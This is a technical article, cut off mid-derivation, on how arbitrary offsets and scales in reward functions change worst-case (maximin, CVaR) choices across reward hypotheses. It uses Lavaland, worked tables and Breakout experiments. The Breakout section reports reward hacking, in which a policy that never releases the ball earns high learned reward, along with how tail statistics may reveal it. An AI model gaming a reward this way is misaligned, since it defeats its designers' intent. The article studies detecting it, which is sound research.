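# Reward scale and normalization in worst-case comparisons across reward hypotheses

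## Why a reward function has no fixed zero or unit

In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a task through a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible event, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Designers often get this function wrong or leave something out. One response is to give the agent several candidate reward functions and have it choose the behaviour whose lowest total reward across the candidates is highest. This requires comparing numbers from different reward functions, but the evidence about what the designer wanted generally does not determine how the numbers from one function correspond to those from another.

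*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the uncertainty with a robot in Lavaland. The robot's designer, Alice, wants it to reach a pot of gold quickly, prefer dirt paths and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function for those terrains and tests it in a world with no others. The robot then goes to work somewhere with lava, which Alice never thought of. She may consider lava ruinous, or she may not care about it. Either way, she could have written the same function, and the robot would have behaved identically in her tests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an agent should treat the written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, and keep the other functions that fit the evidence equally well.

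### The terms, and a small example

The usual formal setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states) and a reward function $R$. The process either stops after a set number of steps or runs forever with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which shrinks rewards the later they come. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its return under $R$ is the total reward it can expect to collect:

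$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\Big].$$

The word also serves for the total along one particular trajectory, written $G$.

Many papers work with linear rewards, where the designer lists features, such as "this cell is grass", and gives each a weight. The return is then $J(\pi) = w^\top \mu(\pi)$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $\mu(\pi)$ holds the feature counts, the expected totals of each feature along the policy's trajectories. A reward hypothesis is one candidate for the reward function the designer intended. An agent can hold several hypotheses, assign each a probability (its credence), and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, which gives a posterior distribution over reward hypotheses.

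In one version of Lavaland, the designer's reward gives +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. On an invented map, the robot moves for ten steps and stays on the target once it arrives. A straight route spends three steps on dirt, one on lava and six on the target. A detour spends six steps on dirt and four on the target. If lava has weight 0, the straight route returns 6.3 and the detour 4.6. If lava has weight −5, the straight route returns only 1.3, and the detour still returns 4.6. The two hypotheses give the same returns on every map without lava, but they favor different routes on this one.

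If we multiply all the second hypothesis's returns by 10 and add 100, the straight route scores 113 and the detour 146, so the detour still wins. For any positive scale $a$ and any offset $b$, the return $aJ(\pi)+b$ exceeds $aJ(\pi')+b$ exactly when $J(\pi)$ exceeds $J(\pi')$. Choices between gambles also stay the same, because the expectation of $aJ+b$ is $a$ times the expectation of $J$, plus $b$. Conversely, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theorem, if the expected values of two utility functions represent the same preferences between lotteries, the functions differ only by a positive scale and an offset.

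So two hypotheses can differ in what Alice wants or in how somebody wrote the numbers down. The disagreement about lava is of the first kind, and a cautious agent should care about it. The difference between 4.6 and 146 for the same detour under the same hypothesis comes only from how the numbers were written.

### Adding a constant to rewards

Designers specify rewards for each step, so it takes some care to see which changes to the rewards only offset the returns. Multiplying every reward by $a$ multiplies every return by $a$. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward produces a pure offset in two common cases, though its size depends on the episode length and discounting. If every episode lasts $H$ steps without discounting, each return rises by $cH$. If the process runs forever with discount factor $\gamma < 1$, each return rises by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100c$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

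Such constants can be much larger than the differences that matter for choice. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) describe a loop of three states that gives a reward of 3 on one transition and 0 on the other two, an average of 1 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the values of the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The constant $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ makes up nearly all of each value, and the states differ by at most about 2. In their experiments, adding a constant to every reward made standard learning algorithms perform much worse, even though it doesn't change the ranking of policies. Algorithms that subtract the average reward were unaffected.

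When episodes vary in length, adding a constant to every step's reward can change the ranking of trajectories. Suppose the Lavaland episode ends on the first step at the target and lava has weight 0. The straight route takes five steps and returns 1.3, while the detour takes seven and returns 1.6 because each extra step on dirt adds a small reward. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward changes the totals to −1.2 and −1.9, so the straight route wins. The constant penalizes longer episodes if it is negative and favors them if it is positive. To preserve the original ranking, the designer would have to keep adding the constant after the episode ends, until the step count reaches the maximum episode length.

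A subtler change is potential-based reward shaping. The designer picks any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and replaces the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Summed along a trajectory with discounting, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. What remains, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) writes it for a trajectory that ends at time $T$, is

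$$G' = G + \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The last potential drops out when terminal states have potential zero, or when the horizon is infinite, $\gamma$ is below 1 and $\Phi$ is bounded. This leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the policy cannot affect because it does not choose the start state. If a time limit cuts the episode short, some of the last potential remains. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a study of shaping in a navigation task, bounds this remainder for a limit of 324 steps at $\gamma^{324}$ times the largest potential, or about 4% of it when $\gamma = 0.99$.

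Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates their theorem with its converse, that among rewards added to transitions, only the potential form, up to a positive affine transformation, preserves optimal policies in every environment. An agent can collect positive shaping rewards on several steps of a loop and still gain nothing by completing it. Adding a constant reward is a special case. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding $c$ at every step equals shaping with the constant potential $c/(\gamma-1)$. This also explains why adding a constant can change which policies are optimal when episodes vary in length, because a constant potential violates the requirement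 that terminal states have potential zero.

For policies compared from one starting state, shaping adds the same offset, $-\Phi(s_0)$, to every return. If the starting state is drawn from the same distribution for every policy, the offset is minus the average potential over that distribution. The offset is no longer a single number when comparing trajectories from different starting states, or when the agent starts somewhere new after training. Two engineers who want the same behaviour could choose different potentials, and their reward functions would have the same optimal policies but returns that could differ by any amount.

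### What the data can settle

Most work on learning rewards uses either demonstrations of behaviour or comparisons between trajectories. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions cannot be told apart even with unlimited data of each kind. When more than one reward function fits even unlimited data, the reward is only partially identifiable.

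For comparisons, the common model has a person choose trajectory 2 over trajectory 1 with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1}+e^{\beta G_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(G_2-G_1)}}.$$

The rationality parameter $\beta$ expresses how reliably the person picks the better trajectory. Only the difference in return, $G_2-G_1$, affects the choice probability, so a constant added to both returns cancels and no number of comparisons can reveal it. The scale of the returns does not cancel, but the comparisons cannot separate it from $\beta$. If the person picks trajectory 2 in 80% of trials, then $\beta(G_2-G_1) = \ln 4 \approx 1.39$, so the gap in return is 1.39 if $\beta = 1$ and 0.69 if $\beta = 2$. The data determine only the product, so setting $\beta$ to 1 chooses a unit. Doing so for every reward hypothesis assumes that the person would be equally reliable about a one-unit difference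 under each of them, which is a claim about the person's mistakes and could be false.

The table gives Skalse and colleagues' results in terms of policy returns. They hold for the environment the data came from, with $\beta$ known where it appears.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Offset still open? | Scale still open? |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Yes | Yes, along with much else |
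| Demonstrations by an agent with softmax (noisy) choices | Yes | No, given $\beta$ |
| Softmax comparisons of whole trajectories | Yes | No, given $\beta$ |
| Preferences between lotteries over whole trajectories | Yes | Yes |
| Softmax comparisons of trajectory fragments of any length | No | No, given $\beta$ |

The last row is the exception because it lets people compare fragments of different lengths, including a single step against an empty fragment. An empty fragment has return zero by definition, so these comparisons reveal the reward of every possible step. It is unclear whether anyone can meaningfully choose between a step and nothing at all. Skalse and colleagues also warn that the "no" entries for scale depend heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. A perfectly reliable judge would reveal only the order of two trajectories, so in this model the information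 about scale comes from the judge's mistakes.

Real people do not choose by softmax, so any error in the noise model also affects a unit derived from $\beta$. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extend the analysis to cases where the assumed model of behaviour is wrong, and they doubt that any simple model can capture how human preferences and behaviour relate.

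Changing the form of the noise does not fix a reward function's zero or unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a model that scores answers to prompts and gives each answer its own Gaussian uncertainty. Preference probabilities stay the same if all the mean rewards shift by the same amount, or if the means and standard deviations are all multiplied by the same positive constant. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, the shift can also differ between prompts. To resolve this, the paper uses another kind of data, the probability that each answer's quality exceeds a stated threshold. Two thresholds are enough to identify each answer's mean and standard deviation.

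Economists found the same obstacle to learning rewards from demonstrations. They estimate people's preferences from sequences of decisions, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the negative results in that field to Hotz and Miller in 1993 and Rust in 1994. The rewards that explain the same behaviour again form the shaping family, with one member for each function of the state. This is because, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains, a softmax agent's choices depend only on differences between the values of its actions in a state, so raising all of those values by the same amount does not change its choices.

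For a softmax agent with $\beta = 1$, the reward $r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s)$ always fits the behaviour perfectly. The softmax value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of $e^{r(s,a)+\gamma V}$ over its actions, where $V$ is the value of what follows. If $V=0$ everywhere, this sum is the sum of the action probabilities, which is 1, so its logarithm is 0. Every state therefore has value zero, including states the agent strongly prefers to avoid, and this zero is an artefact of the algebra. To obtain a single answer, researchers impose a normalization. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes one from econometrics and one from machine learning. Either makes the estimation problem well posed, but the researcher still chooses where zero is.

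The table covers only the environment that produced the data. Alice's test world has no lava, so trajectories from that world do not constrain the reward for lava. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for rewards that may depend on the next state. Wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, the expected reward a learner infers for the new environment could be anything. In a new environment, an agent's hypotheses may therefore differ both because they really disagree and because their offsets and scales are arbitrary, and the returns alone do not show how much of a gap comes from each.

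### Choosing with several hypotheses in hand

This ambiguity need not matter for a single reward function. Skalse and colleagues count an ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the question at hand. Shaping and rescaling are harmless in this sense when the question is which policy is best. However, their analysis takes one reward function at a time, and a cautious agent has to combine several.

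Some worst-case problems have a shared unit. In *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) describe an observer who sees a driver, late for something, doing 100 km/h on a road with a 50 km/h limit. This behaviour fits a reward function under which the driver always goes fast, and another under which the driver breaks the limit only when late. Asked for the driver's speed on a day without hurry, the observer minimizes the largest possible error by answering 75 km/h, which neither hypothesis predicts. The compromise makes sense because both hypotheses make predictions in kilometres per hour, whereas returns under two reward functions have no common unit.

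Write $J_i(\pi)$ for the return of policy $\pi$ under hypothesis $i$ and $p_i$ for the agent's credence in that hypothesis. Maximizing expected value means choosing the policy with the highest credence-weighted average return:

$$\max_\pi \sum_i p_i J_i(\pi).$$

Maximin means choosing the policy whose lowest return across the hypotheses is highest:

$$\max_\pi \min_i J_i(\pi).$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the probability, and the agent chooses the policy for which it is highest:

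$$\max_\pi \; \min_{q} \sum_i q_i J_i(\pi), \quad 0 \le q_i \le p_i/\alpha,\; \sum_i q_i = 1.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the weights $q_i$ must equal the credences, and CVaR is the expected value. When $\alpha$ is at most the smallest credence, all the weight can go to the worst hypothesis, and CVaR equals maximin. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan for the worst case because, with linear rewards, maximizing expected value is the same as planning with the average reward weights, so the agent's uncertainty doesn't affect the plan.

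If an agent on the ten-step map gives 90% credence to harmless lava and 10% to ruinous lava, the expected return is 5.8 for the straight route and 4.6 for the detour. An agent that maximizes expected value therefore drives through the lava. A maximin agent compares the worst-case returns, 1.3 for the straight route and 4.6 for the detour, and takes the detour. An agent using CVaR at 20% also takes the detour, because the worst fifth of the probability is half ruinous and half harmless, and the straight route averages 3.8 over it. These calculations all use the ruinous-lava hypothesis as first written, with returns of 1.3 and 4.6 rather than the equally valid 113 and 146.

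## How offsets and scales change a worst-case choice

Suppose the returns under the ruinous-lava hypothesis are 113 for the straight route and 146 for the detour, instead of 1.3 and 4.6. The harmless-lava hypothesis then gives the lower return for both routes, 6.3 for the straight route and 4.6 for the detour, so the maximin robot takes the straight route through the lava. Alice's possible wishes have not changed. A much smaller adjustment has the same effect. The map has ten steps, so adding 0.34 to every step's reward under the ruinous-lava hypothesis adds 3.4 to both of its returns. The straight route's worst case rises from 1.3 to 4.7 while the detour's stays at 4.6, and the robot again crosses the lava.

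### Three policies under two hypotheses

In this example, an agent has credence 0.4 in hypothesis A and 0.6 in hypothesis B, and it must commit to one of three policies: safe, bold or wait. The table gives the returns as first written, and then with 10 added to every return under B.

| Policy | Return under A | Return under B | Lowest | B plus 10 | Lowest after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
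| safe | 6 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| bold | 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| wait | 3 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 3 |

Maximin first picks safe, because its lowest return, 5, is higher than the lowest return of either other policy. After the change it picks bold, although B still ranks the policies wait, safe, bold from best to worst, and bold's return under B is still 5 less than wait's. If $b$ is the number added to B's returns, maximin picks wait when $b$ is below −2, safe when $b$ is between −2 and 5, and bold when $b$ is above 5.

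CVaR over the worst half of the probability behaves the same way. For safe and bold, B gives the lower return, and its credence of 0.6 covers the whole worst half, so their CVaRs are 5 and 1. For wait, A gives the lower return. Its credence of 0.4 covers four fifths of the worst half and B covers the rest, so the CVaR is $0.8 \times 3 + 0.2 \times 6 = 3.6$, and the agent picks safe. After 10 is added to B's returns, A gives the lower return for all three policies. The CVaRs become 7.8 for safe, 10.2 for bold and 5.6 for wait, so the agent picks bold.

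Splitting B's credence in this way avoids a shortcut that Petrik (2023) warns against in *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides. The shortcut averages every outcome at or below the chosen quantile, which gives wrong answers when the outcomes are discrete. After the change, it would count all of B's probability along with A's and give 11.4 for safe, 10.6 for bold and 10.8 for wait, and the agent would appear unaffected by the offset.

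Adding a constant to every return under one hypothesis doesn't change which action has the highest expected return. With the original numbers, the expected returns are 5.4 for safe, 4.6 for bold and 4.8 for wait, and adding 10 under B raises each by 6. Changing the scale of one hypothesis can change the choice, however. Tripling every return under A makes the expected returns 10.2, 12.6 and 7.2, so the agent picks bold. This has the same effect on the choice as raising the agent's credence in A from 0.4 to two thirds, so an arbitrary unit can change the decision in a way that only evidence should. Safe has the highest expected return only while the factor on A is between 0.5 and 1.5.

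### Offsets can justify any undominated policy

The example is not a special case. Take any undominated policy, meaning one that no other available policy beats under every hypothesis at once, and call it $\pi^*$. From every return under hypothesis $i$, subtract the return of $\pi^*$ under that hypothesis:

$$J'_i(\pi) = J_i(\pi) - J_i(\pi^*).$$

The subtracted number is the same for every policy, so this only changes each hypothesis's offset. The policy $\pi^*$ now returns 0 under every hypothesis, and its lowest return is 0. Any other policy fails to beat $\pi^*$ under at least one hypothesis. Under that hypothesis its new return is 0 or less, so its lowest return is 0 or less too. Therefore $\pi^*$ is a maximin choice. (Another policy can tie with it, by matching $\pi^*$ under one hypothesis and doing at least as well under the rest.)

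All three policies in the example are undominated, and each wins when its own returns become the zero points:

| Policy | After subtracting safe's returns | After subtracting bold's returns | After subtracting wait's returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | (0, 0) | (−4, 4) | (3, −1) |
| bold | (4, −4) | (0, 0) | (7, −5) |
| wait | (−3, 1) | (−7, 5) | (0, 0) |
| Maximin picks | safe | bold | wait |

If one policy has a higher return than another under every hypothesis, it still does after any offsets are added. With finitely many hypotheses, its lowest return also stays higher, so maximin never chooses the dominated policy. Dominated policies are the only ones that maximin rules out for every choice of offsets. A similar argument applies to scales when all the returns are positive.

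Offsets can still justify each of safe, bold and wait when the agent can randomize. The proof holds for any set of available policies, including one that contains mixtures, and no mixture beats any of the three under both hypotheses. Randomizing can still improve the worst case on the original numbers. An agent that follows safe with probability 3/4 and wait with probability 1/4 expects 5.25 under both hypotheses, while safe's worst case is 5.

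As the worst fraction grows, offsets have less effect on which policy CVaR chooses. CVaR scores each policy under the least favourable weighting of the hypotheses that the credences allow. For any given weighting, an offset adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't change their ranking under that weighting. In the example, safe has the highest weighted return whenever A's weight is between 0.25 and 0.5. Over the worst half, A's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.8, and suitable offsets can make any of the three policies win. When the worst fraction exceeds 80%, all the allowed weights on A are between 0.25 and 0.5, so no offset can displace safe. But at 80%, CVaR is already close to expected value and has lost much of the caution that was the reason for using it.

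Hadfield-Menell and colleagues encountered this problem when planning for the worst case in Lavaland. They illustrate it with two actions that have features $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$. If $\phi_2$ is subtracted from the features of both actions, action 2 scores zero under every set of weights $w$, while action 1 scores $w^\top(\phi_1 - \phi_2)$. Unless every set of weights in the posterior favors action 1, its worst case is zero or below, and the planner chooses action 2. Subtracting $\phi_1$ instead would favor action 1 in the same way. Because rewards are linear, subtracting $\phi_2$ changes the return under each hypothesis by a different amount, $-w^\top\phi_2$. These are the offsets used in the proof above.

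An agent's worst-case plan can change with the choice of zero in the feature encoding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly undesirable, because that zero is usually arbitrary. They also prove that evidence doesn't correct it, because adding a constant vector to the features of the training environment leaves the posterior over weights unchanged. They conclude that "rewards need a reference point", and that a planner has to compare each return with something.

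### Why a shared offset or scale does no harm

The trouble comes only from changes that differ between hypotheses. Suppose somebody multiplies the returns under every hypothesis by the same positive $a$ and adds the same $b$. For any weights $q_i$ that sum to 1,

$$\sum_i q_i\,(aJ_i + b) = a\sum_i q_i J_i + b.$$

The least favourable weights stay the same, so each policy's CVaR becomes $a$ times its old value plus $b$, and the ranking of policies does not change. In the example, adding 10 to both columns gives worst cases of 15, 11 and 13, and safe still has the best one. Petrik's slides list these properties, called translation invariance and positive homogeneity, for the expectation, the minimum, CVaR and value at risk (VaR), which is a quantile of the returns.

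A shared scale isn't harmless for every cautious rule. The slides also cover the entropic risk measure,

$$-\frac{1}{\lambda}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda X}\big],$$

where a larger $\lambda$ means more caution. Take the example with 10 added to B, and set $\lambda = 0.01$. Safe scores 11.3 and bold 10.6, so the agent plays safe. Now multiply every return under both hypotheses by 100, as if converting dollars to cents. Bold scores about 1,048 and safe about 692, so the agent goes bold. Petrik counts this dependence on the currency among the reasons why the measure is often impractical.

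A hypothesis-specific offset is easy to mistake for a shared one. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that learns from human comparisons, some of which an adversary has flipped. In each episode, a person compares the agent's trajectory with one fixed reference trajectory, and the agent measures its return relative to the reference's. Ni and Lai show that this subtraction leaves the CVaR differences between policies unchanged. Their CVaR averages over the trajectories a policy might produce under a single reward function, so the reference contributes one constant. If the average ran over reward hypotheses, the reference would generally have a different return under each, and subtracting those returns could change the choice. If the reference trajectory in the example had the same returns as wait, subtracting them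 would take 3 from A and 6 from B, and both maximin and CVaR over the worst half would then pick wait.

### When one hypothesis lies below all the others

With 10 added, returns under B range from 11 to 16, while returns under A range from 3 to 10. Every policy's lowest return is then its return under A, so maximin maximizes the return under A, even though the agent thinks B is more likely. Reordering the returns under B would not change the choice as long as they all stayed above 10. Adding a large enough negative constant to the returns under any hypothesis can make that hypothesis alone determine the choice, however low its credence.

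CVaR limits this only slightly. If a hypothesis with credence $p$ gives every policy a lower value than the other hypotheses do, it receives weight $p/\alpha$, or all the weight if $p$ is at least $\alpha$. When CVaR averages over the worst 5% ($\alpha = 0.05$), such a hypothesis with a credence of 2% receives 40% of the weight.

Economists have studied a version of this problem in which an agent does not know the state of the world and has no probabilities for it. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared several decision rules by the axioms they satisfy, and one set of these axioms singles out maximin. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, noticed that this argument assumes every state has the same set of possible payoffs. In their example, a firm faces either a recession or a boom, and every payoff in the recession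 could be lower than every payoff in the boom.

One example has two acts and two states. Act 1 yields 0 in state 1 and 20 in state 2, while act 2 yields 1 and 10. Maximin picks act 2. But if state 1 can only yield 0 or 1 and state 2 can only yield 10, 20 or 25, a rule that ignores state 1 and maximizes the lowest payoff among the remaining states also satisfies all of Milnor's axioms, and it picks act 1.

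The reason is that only one axiom, Symmetry, compares payoffs across states. It requires that the labels of the states make no difference. For example, an act paying 10 in state 1 and 25 in state 2 must be as good as an act paying 25 in state 1 and 10 in state 2. This only makes sense if both payoffs can occur in both states. When the payoff ranges of a good and a bad state do not overlap, their labels cannot be swapped, so Symmetry does not apply. The other axioms (such as the requirement that an act that pays more in every state is better) do not determine how to trade a loss in one state against a gain in another.

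Puppe and Schlag recover maximin under two conditions. The states' payoff ranges must overlap, and the ranking of acts must stay the same when the agent mixes every act, in the same proportion, with the same state-independent gamble. The second condition lets them shrink all the payoffs into the overlapping range, where Milnor's proof works. The overlap has to be more than a single point. Suppose act 1 yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, act 2 yields 1 in both, and no other payoffs are possible. The ranges then share only the point 1, and the axioms still allow either act to be ranked first. Puppe and Schlag find the same dependence on overlap for minimax regret, which judges each act by its shortfall from the best act in each state.

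Puppe and Schlag assume a single utility function for the outcomes of all states, so a payoff of 1 means the same thing in a recession as in a boom. This makes it meaningful to defend maximin by arguing that the worst state deserves all the attention because that is where the harm happens, although the axioms do not supply that argument. Returns under two reward hypotheses have no shared utility function to make them comparable. If the three policies' returns are the only possible ones, the ranges in the running example overlap as first written (3 to 10 under A, 1 to 6 under B) but stop overlapping when someone adds 10 to B. The same arbitrary constant then determines both which policy maximin picks and whether the axioms support maximin.

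If we treat every possible offset as a separate hypothesis instead of choosing one, every policy's lowest return is minus infinity, and maximin cannot distinguish between policies. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) gives an example of a similar failure in worst-case planning over all the rewards that fit a demonstration. In the example, an expert always takes the first of three actions. If the set of fitting rewards is unbounded, then for any policy, including the expert's own, some reward in the set makes the objective diverge, so every policy solves the problem equally well. Worst-case methods therefore need some restriction on the rewards. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), for example, fixes the mean and standard deviation of every candidate reward under a reference policy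 before searching for the worst one.

### Long episodes in Breakout

A positive constant added to the reward at each step favors longer episodes, so it can mislead an agent even if every hypothesis contains the same constant. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, found what looks like a case of this in Breakout, an Atari game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They gave their method 12 mediocre demonstrations and all the pairwise preferences between them, then drew 100,000 reward hypotheses from the posterior. Each hypothesis was a linear function of 65 learned features, with weights whose absolute values summed to 1. They estimated each policy's return under every hypothesis and reported the mean and the 5th percentile (the VaR at 5%).

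They noticed that policies with longer games also had higher scores. They reasoned that if the learned reward gave a small positive amount at every step, a policy that did the wrong thing for a long time could look good. To test this, they evaluated a policy that never releases the ball, so the game runs until the emulator times out.

| Policy | Average steps | Mean return over the hypotheses | 5th percentile | Actual game score |
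|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (least trained) | 213.8 | 0.8 | −1.7 | 2.2 |
| D (most trained of four) | 1,070.6 | 21.5 | 11.6 | 43.8 |
| Trained on the most probable reward | 29,761.4 | 2,030.4 | 75.7 | 419.7 |
| Never releases the ball | 99,994.0 | 6,256.2 | −134.9 | 0.0 |

The policy that never releases the ball ranks best by the mean, at about 0.06 of reward per step, but worst by the 5th percentile. Brown and Niekum take this as evidence that probabilistic worst-case reasoning can help detect reward hacking, where an agent collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. This is the strongest practical argument for a cautious rule in this setting, because the hypotheses assign different rewards to an untested behaviour, and the lower tail reflects that spread while the mean hides it. Brown and Niekum add that the scale of the true reward is unknown to their method, and that the results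 are most useful for comparing policies with one another.

The margin is small per step. A 5th percentile of −134.9 over 99,994 steps is about −0.0013 per step. If every hypothesis gave 0.0015 more at each step, the 5th percentile for never releasing the ball would rise to about 15, while policy D's would rise only to about 13. Never releasing the ball would then rank above policy D, which scores 43.8. These estimates are calculated from the published figures without rerunning the inference, and demonstrations of different lengths would provide some evidence against such a shift. Still, the shift is less than a tenth of policy D's average reward per step.

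A later paper on the same method, *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), reports mixed results. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, a policy that does nothing had a higher mean return than the best of four partly trained policies (102.5 against 57.6) but a far lower 5th percentile (−1,557.1 against 31.5), so its flaw was again visible in the 5th percentile. But in a new Breakout run, the policy that never releases the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, above the 0.5 of the weakest trained policy. The policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 in the actual game, by far the best result, but had a 5th percentile of −370.2. Ranking policies by the 5th percentile would have put this one last. The paper suggests that the preferences could not show whether hitting the top layers of bricks was good, because this policy's play was too far from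 the demonstrations, the best of which had scored only 32.

The two Breakout runs differ in their features, weight normalization and game length, so the change in the tail has no single clear cause. The later paper also uses a prior that requires the worst demonstration to have a non-negative return. According to the paper, this "simply shifts the range of learned returns" and does not affect how well a hypothesis fits the rankings. The experimenters corrected the ranking by adding one game by each of the two misjudged policies to the demonstrations, ranking the good player's game above the original 12 and the other below them, and running the inference again. The 5th percentile rose to 289.1 for the good player and fell to −13.5 for the policy that never releases the ball.

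## Taking the zero point from the start state or from training

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards are relative and need a reference point, and in the appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* they consider what that point should be. The best reason to choose one deliberately is that the planner has one anyway. With linear rewards, a plan whose feature counts are all zero gets zero reward under every hypothesis, so the planner treats that plan as risk-free. Which plan this is depends on how the engineer encoded the features, and the engineer probably made that choice without noticing.

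On the ten-step Lavaland map, suppose one engineer stores lava as 1 and every other terrain as 0, while a colleague stores lava as 0 and every other terrain as −1. Both encodings carry the same information. Under the ruinous-lava hypothesis, where lava has weight −5, every step earns 5 more in the colleague's version, so the straight route returns 51.3 and the detour 54.6, up from 1.3 and 4.6. Under the harmless-lava hypothesis, they still return 6.3 and 4.6. The first engineer's maximin robot therefore takes the detour, while the colleague's takes the straight route through the lava.

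Subtracting a reference removes this dependence. Write $\phi(\xi)$ for the feature counts along a trajectory $\xi$ and $\phi_{\text{ref}}$ for those of the reference behaviour. The planner then scores a trajectory under hypothesis $i$ by

$$w_i^\top\big(\phi(\xi) - \phi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Adding the same vector to all feature counts changes both terms equally, so the score stays the same. The subtraction also cancels the offset from potential-based shaping, as long as both trajectories begin in the same state. It does not fix the scale, because multiplying one hypothesis's weights by 10 still multiplies its scores by 10, though their signs don't change. Offsets and units therefore don't affect whether a plan is at least as good as the reference under every hypothesis, but units can still affect which of several such plans is chosen.

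### What Alice's reward function reveals

Evidence about what Alice wants does not settle the encoding, and the model of evidence in *Inverse Reward Design* shows why. Alice writes weights $\tilde w$ for a training environment $\tilde M$, and the robot assumes that she tends to write weights that produce good behaviour there, as judged by the weights $w^*$ she really has in mind:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big).$$

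Here $\tilde\phi$ is the vector of expected feature counts for a robot that plans with $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$. The parameter $\beta$ represents how good Alice is at designing rewards. Alice assumes the robot is approximately optimal and follows each trajectory $\xi$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\tilde w^\top\phi(\xi))$, which is the maximum-entropy model of behaviour.

Bayes' rule turns this around into a posterior over what Alice meant:

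$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\big(\beta\, w^\top\tilde\phi(\tilde w')\big)\,d\tilde w'.$$

The normalizer $\tilde Z(w)$ runs over every reward function $\tilde w'$ that Alice could have written instead. It stops the robot from favoring hypotheses under which all behaviour looks good. A hypothesis $w$ gains support when Alice's choice does better under $w$ than her alternatives would have.

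If training contains no lava, the lava weight drops out of both the numerator and the normalizer, so the robot's beliefs about that weight stay the same as its prior, provided the prior treats the weights as independent.

Computing $\tilde Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every alternative reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a finite set of alternatives. The other replaces the integral over reward functions with one over trajectories:

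$$Z(w) = \Big(\int \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))\,d\xi\Big)^{\beta}.$$

With this second normalizer, the robot infers the reward as if it had watched $\beta$ demonstrations with feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The more skilled it believes Alice to be, the larger $\beta$ is.

Proposition 1, the result that shifting the training features leaves the posterior unchanged, holds for both normalizers. Adding a constant vector $\phi_0$ to those features does not change the robot's behaviour in training, so every $\tilde\phi$ becomes $\tilde\phi + \phi_0$. This multiplies the numerator and each term inside the normalizer by $\exp(\beta\, w^\top\phi_0)$. The factor does not depend on $\tilde w'$, so it comes out of the integral and cancels. The same argument works for trajectories.

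This property is good for inference, because the robot's beliefs about Alice should not change when an engineer replaces a column of zeros with a column of minus ones. But the same change can alter what the maximin planner does with the posterior, so one of the two engineers' robots drives into lava even though both have the same beliefs about it.

### Three candidates for the reference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues subtract a number $c_i$ from every return under hypothesis $i$:

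$$\max_\xi \min_i \big[\,w_i^\top\phi(\xi) - c_i\,\big].$$

They consider three ways to set $c_i$. The simplest gives the start state $s_0$ the same value under every hypothesis, for instance by making its features the zero vector. Over a trajectory of $H$ steps this gives

$$c_i = H\, w_i^\top\phi(s_0),$$

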